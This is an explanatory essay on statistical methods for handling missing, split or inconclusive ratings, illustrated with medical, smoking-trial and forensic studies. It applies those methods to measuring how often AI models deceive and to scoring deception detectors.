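Dropping difficult items can also make a detector look better than it is, a problem that diagnostic researchers call spectrum bias. A test's accuracy varies between groups of patients, so a study of only some groups can give a misleading figure for the others. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 11%. Studies that did not do this reported true positive rates of 100% and false positive rates of at most about 8%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have left out complex cases or ambiguous results.

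Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, show the effect within a single study of CT scans for bladder cancer. About 15% of the scans gave a valid result that was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. When these were left out, 99% of the results were correct and there were almost no false positives. When they were included in the total, only 84% were correct. If doctors used the scan in place of the usual first examination, they would have to investigate every patient with an unclear result, much as they would after a positive one. Counting unclear results as positive raises the false positive rate to 17% and lowers the share of positive results that are really cancer from 99% to 58%.

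Researchers still commonly leave missing and inconclusive results out of their analyses. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries, did this. Readers often cannot tell whether a study has done so. Shinkins and colleagues looked at 22 reviews covering 1,156 diagnostic studies and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had any such results.

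### The 3×2 table and "intention to diagnose"

The usual table for a diagnostic test has four cells, because the test is positive or negative and the patient does or does not have the disease. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) proposed adding a row for results that are neither positive nor negative, which makes six cells. The table then shows how many such results there were and whether they were more common among people with the disease.

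*Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) combines this table with a strict rule for the extra row, called "intention to diagnose", which counts every unreadable result as a mistake.

| Test result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | True positive | False positive |
| Unreadable | Counts as a false negative | Counts as a false positive |
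| Negative | False negative | True negative |

Schuetz and colleagues searched for studies that compared coronary CT angiography with conventional angiography, in which doctors thread a catheter to the heart. Of 120 eligible studies, 26, with 2,298 patients, reported enough detail to fill in all six cells. The true positive rate was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% under intention to diagnose. The area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.99 to 0.93. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They concluded that the lower figures describe the scan's performance more realistically.

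*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model and compared four ways of treating the unreadable scans.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 98.0% | 12.6% | 88.4% |
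| Count as positive | 98.1% | 24.1% | 78.9% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 11.0% | 88.4% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 23.8% | 78.0% |

Ma and colleagues argue that leaving out unreadable scans need not exaggerate accuracy. If the chance of a scan being unreadable depends on whether the patient has the disease, but not on what the scan would have shown, the readable scans of people with the disease are a fair sample of all such scans, so their true positive rate is unbiased. The same is true of the false positive rate among people without the disease. The estimated share of patients with the disease could still be wrong, which would also distort the estimated share of positive results that are correct. In their simulation, a test had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a tenth of its results were unreadable at random. Leaving those results out gave nearly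 the right rates, while intention to diagnose gave about 61% and 21%.

Their assumption is doubtful for heart scans. Calcium deposits make vessels hard to read, and a doctor forced to interpret such a scan would probably make more mistakes than usual. Intention to diagnose, however, assumes that the doctor would be wrong every time, which is worse than chance. It also does not match hospital practice. Paech and Weston (2011), in *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness*, note that patients with an unreadable scan will most probably go on to conventional angiography, as they would after a positive one. The row that counts unreadable scans as positive is therefore the most useful for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the scan.

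The choice to exclude unreadable results matters more when there are many of them. Paech and Weston called exclusion the least preferred option, yet adding the studies that had excluded unclear scans only changed their pooled true positive rate from 98.2% to 98.0%. This is weak evidence that exclusion is harmless, because they added only four studies. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which examined candidates for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% when the researchers excluded these vessels and 66% when they included them. Such a drop can also reflect old equipment. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, scanners with fewer than 64 detector rows produced most of the unreadable results.

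### Testing a detector on clear items only

In the heart studies, the test sometimes gave no answer, but the reference standard almost always did. Ma and colleagues report that inconclusive results from conventional angiography made up only 0.1%. With human ratings the reverse is often true, because an automatic detector can give an answer for every transcript while the raters who supply the reference standard disagree on many of them. In the running example, they disagreed on 150 of the 800 rated transcripts, or 19%.

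Suppose the majority vote serves as the label, and a deception detector agrees with it on 95% of the 650 unanimous transcripts and 60% of the 150 split ones. A developer who drops the split transcripts will report 95% accuracy. Including them gives (617.5 + 90)/800, or 88.4%.

Dropping the split transcripts can also change which detector looks best. Suppose a second detector is right on 92% of the clear transcripts and 80% of the split ones. Its overall accuracy is 89.8%, slightly better than the original detector's, but its accuracy on the clear transcripts is three points lower. A developer who scored only the clear transcripts would choose the original, which is the wrong choice if the purpose is to catch subtle deception.

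Accuracy on readable scans is useful to a doctor, who can see when a scan is unreadable and order another test. But someone who runs a deception detector on new transcripts has no human ratings for them, so they cannot tell which ones raters would have split on, and therefore which ones the 95% applies to.

Work on online toxicity showed how much ignoring disagreement can inflate scores. Gordon and colleagues studied a well-known task in which classifiers had reached an AUC of 0.95. To separate slips from settled opinions, they estimated how often annotators would contradict their own usual answer. They then compared predictions with each annotator's settled opinion instead of one combined label. By this measure, even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly had an AUC of only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects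 in pictures, where people mostly agree. The inflation in this study came from merging votes, but dropping disputed items also keeps disagreement out of the score.

### The case for leaving items out

The labels on split transcripts are less reliable, so a detector's score on them partly measures the raters' mistakes. Suppose the majority is right on 75% of the split transcripts. A perfect detector would then agree with only 75% of these labels. If a detector agrees with 60% of them and its errors are unrelated to the raters', it is right on 70% of the split transcripts (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6). Taking the unanimous labels as correct, its true accuracy on all 800 transcripts would be 90.3%, so 88.4% is slightly too low. Dropping the split transcripts avoids this problem, but the resulting 95% is further from the true accuracy.

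A clean test set works well for a narrower question, such as whether a detector can recognise blatant deception at all. A detector that fails on transcripts where three people agreed is unlikely to do better on the rest, so the developer can reject it without settling any disputes. A good score shows only that the detector is worth testing on harder cases. A 2026 dataset for lie detectors excludes borderline cases. Asad and colleagues reported an F1 score that likewise covers only responses that annotators felt able to classify.

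Leaving out unrated items can also be right when they fall outside the group of interest. If a developer only wants to make a claim about short transcripts, gaps among the long ones do not matter. *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024) makes this point about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. In its simulation, only untreated people had missing data. The estimated effect on the treated was 0.220 both with complete data and under three different patterns of gaps, while the estimate for everyone was 0.180 with complete data and ranged from 0.172 to 0.185 under those patterns. A fourth pattern raised the estimate for the treated to 0.271. Gaps among the untreated could distort this estimate because the untreated served as the comparison group.

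Whether an item can be left out also depends on why it lacks a clear rating. In the bladder cancer study, the researchers left out five of 747 scans because of technical failures they had found to be unrelated to the disease, and they reported the causes. Shinkins and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they think dropping a valid result merely because it is unclear is rarely justified. For ratings, the equivalent would be to drop a transcript corrupted by a storage fault but keep one on which three careful raters disagreed.

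Anyone who does use a clean test set should report how much it leaves out. Stahlmann and colleagues describe methods that exclude a middle range of test scores and calculate accuracy only for the rest. They accept this if the report makes clear which results the accuracy applies to, and warn that otherwise the test will seem far better than it is. In the running example, the developer could report 95% accuracy on the 650 transcripts with unanimous ratings, which are 81% of those rated and 65% of those sent out. The developer should also report how many transcripts were removed for each majority verdict (60 "yes" and 90 "no"), because readers could not tell from the total of 150 that nearly half of the apparent deception had been removed.

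## Filling gaps with a default value

An analyst can keep every item in the total by giving the same answer, a default value, to each one without a clear label. In the running example, a default of "no" for all 350 disputed and unrated transcripts gives a deception rate of 6.5%, and a default of "yes" gives 41.5%. Either default assumes that all 350 have the same true value. The lower figure is right only if none of them is deceptive, which is hard to believe when two of the three raters said "yes" to 60 of them.

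For unrated items, the size of the error follows from simple algebra. Let r be the share of items with a rating, m the share of real cases among the unrated items, and d the default (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). If the ratings themselves are correct, then

reported rate − true rate = (1 − r)(d − m)

In the follow-up imagined earlier, 40% of the sampled unrated transcripts were deceptive, which put the overall rate at 20.5%. If that is right, marking all 200 unrated transcripts "no" by default gives a rate of 12.5%, which is eight points too low, and marking them all "yes" gives 32.5%, which is twelve points too high.

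A default also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the usual formulas treat assumed answers as real observations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 8% if all 350 open transcripts are filled with "no", and from about 38% to 45% if they are filled with "yes". Neither interval contains 20.5%.

### Any flag, or only unanimous flags

Some developers apply a default only to split votes. If split votes default to yes, 215 of the 800 rated transcripts (26.9%) count as deceptive, compared with 65 (8.1%) if they default to no. The majority vote gave 15.6%.

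Under both rules, the answer depends on how many raters see each item, a drawback that is easy to miss. Suppose again that 20% of transcripts are deceptive, and that each rater independently flags 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones.

| Raters per transcript | Reported rate, any flag | Reported rate, unanimous flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 10.3% |
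| 5 | 38.1% | 6.6% |

A single rater gets the rate right here only because the missed lies and the false alarms happen to cancel. Adding raters makes it more likely that at least one will flag an honest transcript by mistake, and that at least one will miss a lie and prevent a unanimous verdict. If a developer gave an old model's transcripts to three raters and a new model's to five, the measured deception rate would rise by about seven percentage points under the any-flag rule, even if the models were equally deceptive.

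### "Missing means smoking"

In trials of quitting smoking, many participants never report whether they quit. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of self-report and biochemically verified tobacco abstinence outcomes with missing data*, cite an estimate that around 80% of trial reports use the same default, counting all of these participants as smokers.

In 2005 Robert West and colleagues wrote this practice into the Russell Standard, a set of six criteria for measuring success in such trials. Investigators count participants as smokers if their status at the final follow-up cannot be determined, but exclude those who have died or moved to an untraceable address. *Assessing smoking cessation performance in NHS Stop Smoking Services* (West, 2005) sets out a version for clinics in Britain's National Health Service. Some clinics were claiming very high quit rates by interpreting government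 guidance generously, and their differing criteria made it hard to tell what worked best. A shared default is appealing in that setting because a clinic cannot improve its figures by losing touch with the people it failed to help.

Hajek and West defended the default in 2010 because people who quit are usually keen to tell those who treated them, while those who fail are embarrassed. There was little direct evidence for this. *Transdermal Nicotine Patches with Low-Intensity Support to Aid Smoking Cessation* (Foulds, Stapleton and colleagues, 1993) provided some support from a trial among hospital outpatients, but only about fifty participants had missing outcomes. Jackson, Mason and colleagues saw no reason why a hospital finding should apply to an internet trial such as iQuit.

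Two later studies traced people who had called Sweden's telephone quitline but had not returned a follow-up questionnaire. Tomson, Björnström and colleagues (2005), in *Are non-responders in a quitline evaluation more likely to be smokers?*, tried to phone 84 of them and interviewed 46. Of these, 39% said they had been smoke-free when the questionnaire arrived, compared with 31% of the people who had returned it. Nohlert, Öhrvik and Helgason (2016), in *Non-responders in a quitline evaluation are more likely to be smokers*, found the opposite. Two and a half to four years after their first call, 32% of the original non-responders were smoke-free, compared with 54% of the original responders.

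The studies disagree about whether non-responders smoke more than responders, but both are evidence against the default. Even if everyone who also failed to answer the second time is counted as smoking, 21% of the non-responders in the earlier study and 20% in the later one reported having quit. Their reasons for not answering were often mundane. Of the 46 people whom Tomson and colleagues interviewed, 16 said they had returned the questionnaire, and 9 had moved or never received it. Only 6 had not answered because they were smoking and thought the questionnaire was for people who had quit, which is closer to what Hajek and West had in mind.

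Nohlert and colleagues suggest multiplying the quit rate among responders by 0.8 when 55–65% of people respond. The default lowers the rate much more, since at a 60% response rate it amounts to multiplying by 0.6.

Errors from default values can also accumulate when a study has several stages. Zhang and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,217 college smokers were due to complete a survey after six months, and those who reported having quit were then asked for a urine sample. The survey was completed by 981 people, and 264 of them reported having quit. Of these, 182 provided urine, 177 samples were large enough to test, and 153 confirmed the report. If every gap at either stage counts as a failure, the quit rate is 153/1,217, or 12.6%. If the missing samples would have confirmed quitting as often as the tested ones, and nonrespondents had quit as often as respondents, the rate is 23.3%.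 Errors can accumulate in the same way when a developer counts a transcript as deceptive only if an AI judge flags it and a person then confirms the flag.

The default is still in use. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review, follows the Cochrane Tobacco Addiction Group's standard practice of counting missing participants as smokers, and calls this conservative. For side effects, however, it includes only people available for follow-up. *Nicotine Dependence and Quit Self-Confidence in a Smoking Cessation Program*, a study of Japanese workers, uses the default only in a sensitivity analysis. This is more defensible because it shows how much the result would change under one extreme assumption.

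### Last observation carried forward

Another common default is each participant's most recent result, a method known as "last observation carried forward". If someone was smoke-free after one month and then dropped out, the analyst records them as smoke-free at six months, whereas "missing means smoking" would count them as a smoker. Leurent, Crawford and colleagues (2013) observe in *Sensitivity analyses for trials with missing data* that researchers in each field tend to favour one approach. Weight-loss trials typically carry forward the last measurement or the one taken at the start, and researchers often ignore the assumptions behind these choices.

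Carrying a value forward assumes that nothing has changed since the last measurement. In the Swedish quitline data, 67 people answered both at 12 months and in the later study by Nohlert and colleagues. Of these, 9 had gone from smoke-free to smoking and 13 from smoking to smoke-free. Carrying forward the 12-month answers would therefore have been wrong for 22 people, a third of the group. The overall smoke-free rate would have been only six points too low, at 48% instead of 54%, because most of the errors cancelled out. That might be tolerable for someone who needs only the overall rate, but the carried-forward answers would be useless for finding out who relapses.

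A developer does something similar by reusing an old model's labels for prompts on which nobody has rated the new model. Suppose the old model deceived users on 20% of prompts and the new one does so on 10%, but raters have labelled only a random 60% of the new model's answers. Using the old labels for the rest gives an estimate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, so the improvement appears to be six percentage points instead of ten. If the new model were worse, the method would understate the deterioration in the same way.

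*Analysis of binary outcomes with missing data* (Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas, 2007) describes how to relax both defaults by allowing the relation between missingness and the outcome to be imperfect. "Missing means smoking" is the extreme case in which that relation is perfect.

### Why a cautious default is not cautious in comparisons

When a trial compares quit rates between groups, the "missing means smoking" default can exaggerate the difference, or create one where none exists, even if it lowers both rates. The usual defence of the default is that it cannot exaggerate a group's own quit rate, at least if people report their smoking truthfully.

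Suppose two models each show a behaviour in 20% of items, and ratings are missing completely at random for 10% of model A's items and 30% of model B's.

| Treatment of unrated items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 20% | 20% |
| Default "no" | 18% | 14% |
| Default "yes" | 28% | 44% |

B looks safer with a default of "no" and much more dangerous with a default of "yes". With 1,000 items per model, even the four-point gap in the middle row would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.015).

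Equal response rates do not solve the problem, as *Simple sensitivity methods to validly and appropriately address missing cessation outcomes* (2010) points out for smoking trials. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 items, of which 200 show the behaviour, and raters leave 200 of each model's items unrated. If B's gaps are random, they will hide about 40 cases, and B's reported rate under a default of "no" will be 16%. If raters tend to skip the transcripts from A that show the behaviour, perhaps because it is more upsetting there, A's gaps might hide 80 cases, and its reported rate will be 12%. The comparison is fair under this default only if the hidden cases make up the same share of all items for both models, and nobody can check that from the ratings.

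Filling gaps with a default can also reverse the ranking of real studies. *Impact of a Statewide Internet-Based Tobacco Cessation Intervention* reports a quit rate of 17.0% among the 78% of participants who responded, and 13.2% with missing participants counted as smokers. It contrasts these figures with an earlier internet study that had a response rate of only 25.6% and quit rates of 30% and 7% respectively. The earlier programme looks better among responders and worse under the default. Neither comparison is reliable, but the default clearly favours the study with the higher response rate.

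In a trial, the treatment can affect who responds. In *Effectiveness of the Offer of the Smoke Free Smartphone App*, 33.8% of the people offered the app responded to the final follow-up, compared with 36.4% of those not offered it. If the missing responses were unrelated to smoking, counting them as failures would make the app look slightly less effective. Jackson, Mason and colleagues cite a finding that, compared with leaving missing participants out, this default is as likely to overstate a treatment's effect as to understate it.

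### Inconclusive results in forensic and medical tests

In smoking research the default counts against the treatment, but forensic scientists have often used one that favours the examiner. In a typical accuracy study, firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases whose source the researchers know. They say whether the items came from the same gun or different guns, or call the comparison "inconclusive". The resulting error rates matter to American judges because, as *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* explains, the Supreme Court listed error rates in 1993 among the factors to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence.

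*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) reports that researchers almost always count "inconclusive" as a correct answer. To get the false positive rate, they usually divide the number of wrong matches by the number of comparisons between different guns, including the inconclusive ones. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that tests examiners' proficiency, counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. Khan and Carriquiry, citing an expert's trial testimony, say high error rates in firearms work seem to have partly prompted the change.

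The choice matters because examiners so often answer "inconclusive". In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, with estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, well over 40% of the answers in this study were inconclusive. For example, suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns and call 7 pairs matches, 593 non-matches and 400 inconclusive.

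| "Inconclusive" counts as | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7/1,000 | 0.7% |
| Missing | 7/600 | 1.2% |
| An error | 407/1,000 | 40.7% |

If inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner who gives no other answer will have a perfect record. If they all count as errors, an examiner who rightly declines to judge a badly damaged bullet gets the same mark as one who wrongly links it to a suspect's gun. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be right or wrong, so neither rule works and someone has to decide whether the evidence was good enough to support an answer. They propose two study designs for this. In one, as described in a commentary by Weller and Morris (2020), a panel of expert examiners would decide beforehand when an inconclusive answer should count as an error.

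Treating inconclusive answers as missing also discards evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that inconclusive answers were frequent and were evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns, which would favour an innocent suspect. They recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive answers to the defence. An analyst who turns "cannot tell" into "no" may lose the same kind of evidence about a transcript.

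The medical simulation by Ma and colleagues also shows how simpler defaults bias estimates. When a tenth of a test's results were unreadable at random, counting them as positive raised the estimated true positive rate only from 70% to about 73%, but raised the false positive rate from 10% to about 21%. None of the 95% confidence intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value. Counting the unreadable results as negative lowered the true positive rate to about 61% and the false positive rate to about 9%. When a fifth of the results from healthy people were unreadable, counting them as positive raised the false positive rate to about 30%.

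A default can therefore cause large errors even when the gaps are harmless. Stahlmann and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that counting all such results as positive, or all as negative, is likely to bias accuracy and often understates its variability. Simple defaults can still show how accuracy changes under different assumptions. The worst-case rule, called intention to diagnose, gives a lower bound on accuracy.

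### Defaults in AI evaluation

When people choose the better of two answers, analysts often score a tie as half a win for each model. If raters prefer model A in 300 of 1,000 pairs, prefer model B in 200 and call the rest ties, A's score is 55%. Without the ties it would be 60%. A half-win is reasonable for a real tie, because the rater judged the answers to be about equally good, but it is a poor default for pairs that nobody rated. If raters would prefer A in 70% of all pairs but 40% of pairs go unrated at random, scoring the gaps as half-wins gives A 62% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%), which understates its lead.

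An AI judge can also fail to give a usable answer, for example by writing a long discussion without the required score. If the software records this as a failure by the model under test, the judge's mistake lowers that model's score. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, but the judge's output is unreadable for 2% of one model's answers and 12% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes longer answers. If the unreadable outputs are unrelated to correctness, the models will score 78.4% and 70.4%. Running the judge again may recover many of the missing scores, and reporting the number of unreadable outputs for each model would at least reveal the problem.

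Defaults can also enter a dataset as labels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, presumes some of its transcripts are benign, which amounts to a default of "no". Anyone who uses such labels to test a detector needs to know which ones a reviewer assigned and which were presumed. Otherwise, if the detector finds a real problem in an unreviewed transcript, it will be counted as a false positive.

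### When a default is legitimate

A default is a sensible rule for deciding what to do with an item. Suppose overlooking a deceptive transcript is twenty times as bad as spending the time on a human review, and a review always finds the truth. Reviewing a transcript is then worthwhile whenever the chance of deception is above 5%. If 40% of the unrated transcripts in the running example are deceptive, they are clearly worth reviewing, and the developer may well want to review every split vote too. The developer can send all 350 open transcripts to a reviewer without having to report that 41.5% of transcripts are deceptive.

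A default can also follow from the definition of the outcome, so that no assumption is needed. The Smoke Free trial measured continuous abstinence, which a single report of smoking was enough to rule out. Of the 2,040 people who did not respond at the end, 213 had reported smoking at an earlier follow-up, so the researchers could classify them as smokers without guessing. Similarly, if a developer wants to know whether a model stays honest throughout ten conversations, one clearly deceptive conversation shows that it did not, even if nobody rated the other nine. If the task is to produce a file that another program can read, an unreadable file counts as a failure by the model under test, but an unreadable verdict from the judge should not be counted as one.

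When an organisation needs a default for accountability, as the stop-smoking clinics did, the default should count against whoever can prevent the gaps. A clinic that must count lost patients as smokers has a reason to keep phoning them. A developer who may count unrated transcripts as honest has a reason to leave the awkward ones unrated, and an examiner whose inconclusive answers count as correct has a reason to avoid difficult decisions. Counting unrated transcripts as deceptive would give the developer a reason to get them rated, but the resulting figure, like the combined 32.5% discussed earlier, would be a poor measure of the model.

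## Weighting and imputing from what is known about each item

A default value gives every unrated item the same rating, even though the dataset usually holds some information about each one. In the running example, the developer knows the length of every transcript, and raters found deception in 28.75% of the long transcripts they rated but only 10% of the short ones. Three methods can use length to correct the overall deception rate. Weighting makes some rated items count for more, multiple imputation fills in missing ratings with plausible values, and the doubly robust estimator combines predictions with weights. All three require ratings to be missing at random, given length. The calculations also treat the majority vote as correct.

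### Weighting by response probability

Each rated transcript gets a weight of one divided by its response probability, so that it also represents similar transcripts that nobody rated.

| | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to raters | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Rated | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Response probability | 0.933 | 0.600 | |
| Weight | 1.071 | 1.667 | |
| "Yes" by majority | 56 | 69 | 125 |
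| Weighted "yes" | 60 | 115 | 175 |

The weighted rate is 175/1,000, or 17.5%, compared with 15.6% for the rated transcripts alone. In symbols, with π(X) for the response probability of an item with features X, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, credit this idea to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it for surveys in 1952. It works because a share π(X) of the deceptive items with features X get a rating, so dividing the number rated by π(X) recovers their total number. If deceptive transcripts are less likely to get a rating than honest ones of the same length, dividing by the probability for all transcripts of that length gives too low a total. Weighting by length implies that 50 of the 200 unrated transcripts (25%) are deceptive. In the follow-up imagined earlier, 40% of them were deceptive and the overall rate was 20.5%,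 so weighting would have removed only about two fifths of the error.

With only two lengths, the developer can find the response probabilities by counting. With many features, such as length, topic, language and date, most combinations contain too few items for that, so analysts usually estimate the probabilities with a logistic regression. The standard error should allow for the uncertainty in the weights. *Dealing with indeterminate outcomes in antimalarial drug efficacy trials* did this by bootstrapping: it drew 200 new samples from the data with replacement, repeated the whole calculation on each and measured how much the results varied. In those trials, an outcome could be unclear only if malaria parasites reappeared, because the researchers then had to tell a returning infection from a new one, so patients whose parasites never reappeared kept a weight of one.

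### Extreme weights and items nobody could have rated

Weighting reduces precision only slightly in the running example because the weights are similar. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of ratings is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 800 weighted ratings give the same precision as about 760 equally weighted ones.

Weighting loses much more precision when some response probabilities are small. In a different batch of 1,000 transcripts, raters might return ratings for all 900 of ordinary length but only 2 of the 100 very long ones. Each of those two would have a weight of 50, so changing one verdict would move the overall rate by five percentage points. The 902 ratings would give only about as much precision as 170 equally weighted ones.

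Small probabilities also magnify mistakes in the model that estimates them. If the true probability is 0.04 and the model estimates 0.02, the weight is 50 instead of 25. The same error at a probability of 0.60 barely changes the weight. Kang and Schafer point out that survey designers can avoid very small sampling probabilities because they choose them, but nobody sets the probability that a person responds. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some bias. With a cap of 10, the two very long transcripts would represent only 20 of the 100. Zeng and colleagues suggest balancing weights as a more stable alternative, which aim directly to make the rated items resemble the full set in their recorded features.

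An item that had no chance of being rated has a response probability of zero, so no weight can represent it. If 50 of the 160 unrated long transcripts in the running example had exceeded the rating platform's size limit, the response probability for the other 350 long transcripts would be 240/350, and the weighted rate for the 950 transcripts that raters could have opened would be 16.9%. The rate for all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 16.1% to 21.1%, depending on the rate among the 50 oversized ones. A developer who did not know about the limit would still calculate 17.5%, without any warning that this result depends on oversized transcripts being like other long ones. The developer should therefore check for such limits before calculating weights.

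### Multiple imputation

An analyst can predict the missing ratings instead of giving rated transcripts more weight. If unrated transcripts resemble rated ones of the same length, about 4 of the 40 unrated short ones and 46 of the 160 unrated long ones are deceptive. Adding these 50 to the 125 known cases again gives a deception rate of 17.5%. Both methods assume this resemblance, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

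Sterne, White and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, explain that filling each gap once and treating the predictions as real ratings usually makes standard errors too small, because the calculation ignores the uncertainty about the missing values. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, warn that another common shortcut, filling every gap with the average of the observed values, can produce biased estimates and artificially narrow confidence intervals. In the running example, using the average would also leave the rate at 15.6%.

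Multiple imputation deals with this uncertainty in three steps.

1. Draw. The analyst makes several copies of the dataset and fills the gaps in each with random draws. The rates of 10% and 28.75% are themselves estimates, so for each copy the analyst first draws a plausible deception rate for each length. Each unrated transcript then gets a "yes" or "no" at random, with the drawn rate as its chance of a "yes".
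2. Analyse. The analyst calculates the result and its standard error separately for each copy, as if it had been complete from the start.
3. Pool. The final estimate is the average of the separate results, and a formula known as Rubin's rule gives its variance.

Rubin's rule is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where m is the number of completed datasets, W is the average of their squared standard errors, and B is the variance of the estimates between them. W measures the uncertainty that would remain even if every item had a rating, and B measures the uncertainty due to the gaps. The extra B/m allows for the fact that the analyst averages only m sets of draws.

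For example, five completed versions of the running example might contain 166, 169, 174, 181 and 185 deceptive transcripts. The average is 175, or 17.5%. In squared percentage points, W is 1.44 and B is 0.635, so

T = 1.44 + 1.2 × 0.635 = 2.21

The standard error is the square root of T, about 1.5 percentage points, so the pooled 95% confidence interval runs from about 14.5% to 20.5%. An analyst who had made only one of these datasets would have reported a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is a fifth too small, and an estimate between 16.6% and 18.5%, depending on the dataset.

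The adjustment can be much smaller. *Rubin's Rules*, a textbook chapter, works through a case with three imputations in which W is 0.796 and B is 0.040, so the standard error rises only from 0.892 to 0.921. The size of B depends on how many values are missing and how well the other variables predict them.

Sterne and colleagues suggest using at least 20 imputations, rather than the five that analysts once thought were enough, so that the result depends less on random variation in the imputed values. For a single yes-or-no rating, the extra computing is trivial.

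### What the imputation model must include

The imputation model must include every variable the later analysis will use. Leaving one out can weaken or hide the relationship the analysis is meant to measure.

If the developer ignored length and drew every missing rating at the overall rate of 15.6%, about 25 of the 160 unrated long transcripts and 6 of the 40 unrated short ones would get a "yes". In the completed data, 23.5% of long transcripts and 10.4% of short ones would be labelled deceptive. The gap would shrink from 18.75 percentage points to about 13, because the imputed ratings would not depend on length.

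The same applies when the rating is a predictor. To study whether users are less likely to return after a deceptive conversation, the developer should impute the missing deception ratings using data on whether each user returned. Whether a user returned is evidence about the missing rating if the two are related, so using it is not circular. Leaving it out would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

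Sterne and colleagues describe a case of this mistake. QRISK, a tool for predicting heart disease and stroke from British medical records, originally showed no relation between cardiovascular risk and cholesterol, measured as the ratio of total cholesterol to the "good" kind, HDL. This was surprising, and patients with complete records showed a clear association. The researchers had left cardiovascular disease out of the model that imputed cholesterol. They had also calculated the ratio from separately imputed values, which produced some extreme results. Because 70% of the HDL values were missing, these errors had a large effect. A revised imputation restored the association.

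Sterne and colleagues also recommend including variables that predict the missing values or affect whether they are missing, even if the later analysis does not use them. This is usually good advice, but it has exceptions. In the Stockholm health survey described earlier, adjusting for income could have introduced bias.

A model that includes the right variables can still impute ratings badly if it gets the relationship between them wrong. *Multiple imputation of missing data under missing at random* found that the simple linear relationships standard software assumes by default can bias the results. For instance, if deception were most common in transcripts of medium length, a model that assumed a steady rise with length would impute too many "yes" ratings for the longest ones. The study also found that predictive mean matching can reduce such errors. This method finds rated items whose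 predicted values are close to that of the unrated item, and copies the actual rating of one of them.

Readers can judge an imputation only if they know what went into it. Sterne and colleagues found 59 articles using multiple imputation in four leading medical journals from 2002 to 2007, and only five of them listed the variables in the imputation model.

### Choosing between weighting and imputation

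The choice between weighting and imputation makes little difference when each transcript has a single rating, but it matters more when raters answer many questions about each transcript. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) note in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* that weighting requires a model only of whether a record is complete, while imputation requires a model of all the missing answers together. Imputation is therefore more complex, but it is generally more precise because it uses the answers in partly completed records.

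If a form with ten questions lacks one answer, weighting only the complete forms would discard the other nine. Seaman, White and colleagues discuss a compromise that imputes isolated gaps and uses weights for larger blocks of missing data. They warn that faults in either the imputation model or the weighting model can cause serious bias if a lot of data is missing. A developer could impute one or two skipped questions on a form and use weights to represent transcripts with no answers.

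### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting needs the right response probabilities, and imputation needs the right predictions. The doubly robust estimator uses both, and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. With μ̂(X) for the predicted rating of an item with features X, and π̂(X) for its estimated response probability, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [ μ̂(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) / π̂(Xᵢ) ]

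The first term predicts a rating for every item, rated or not. The second term weights the prediction errors on the rated items, where they are known, to estimate the total error over all items.

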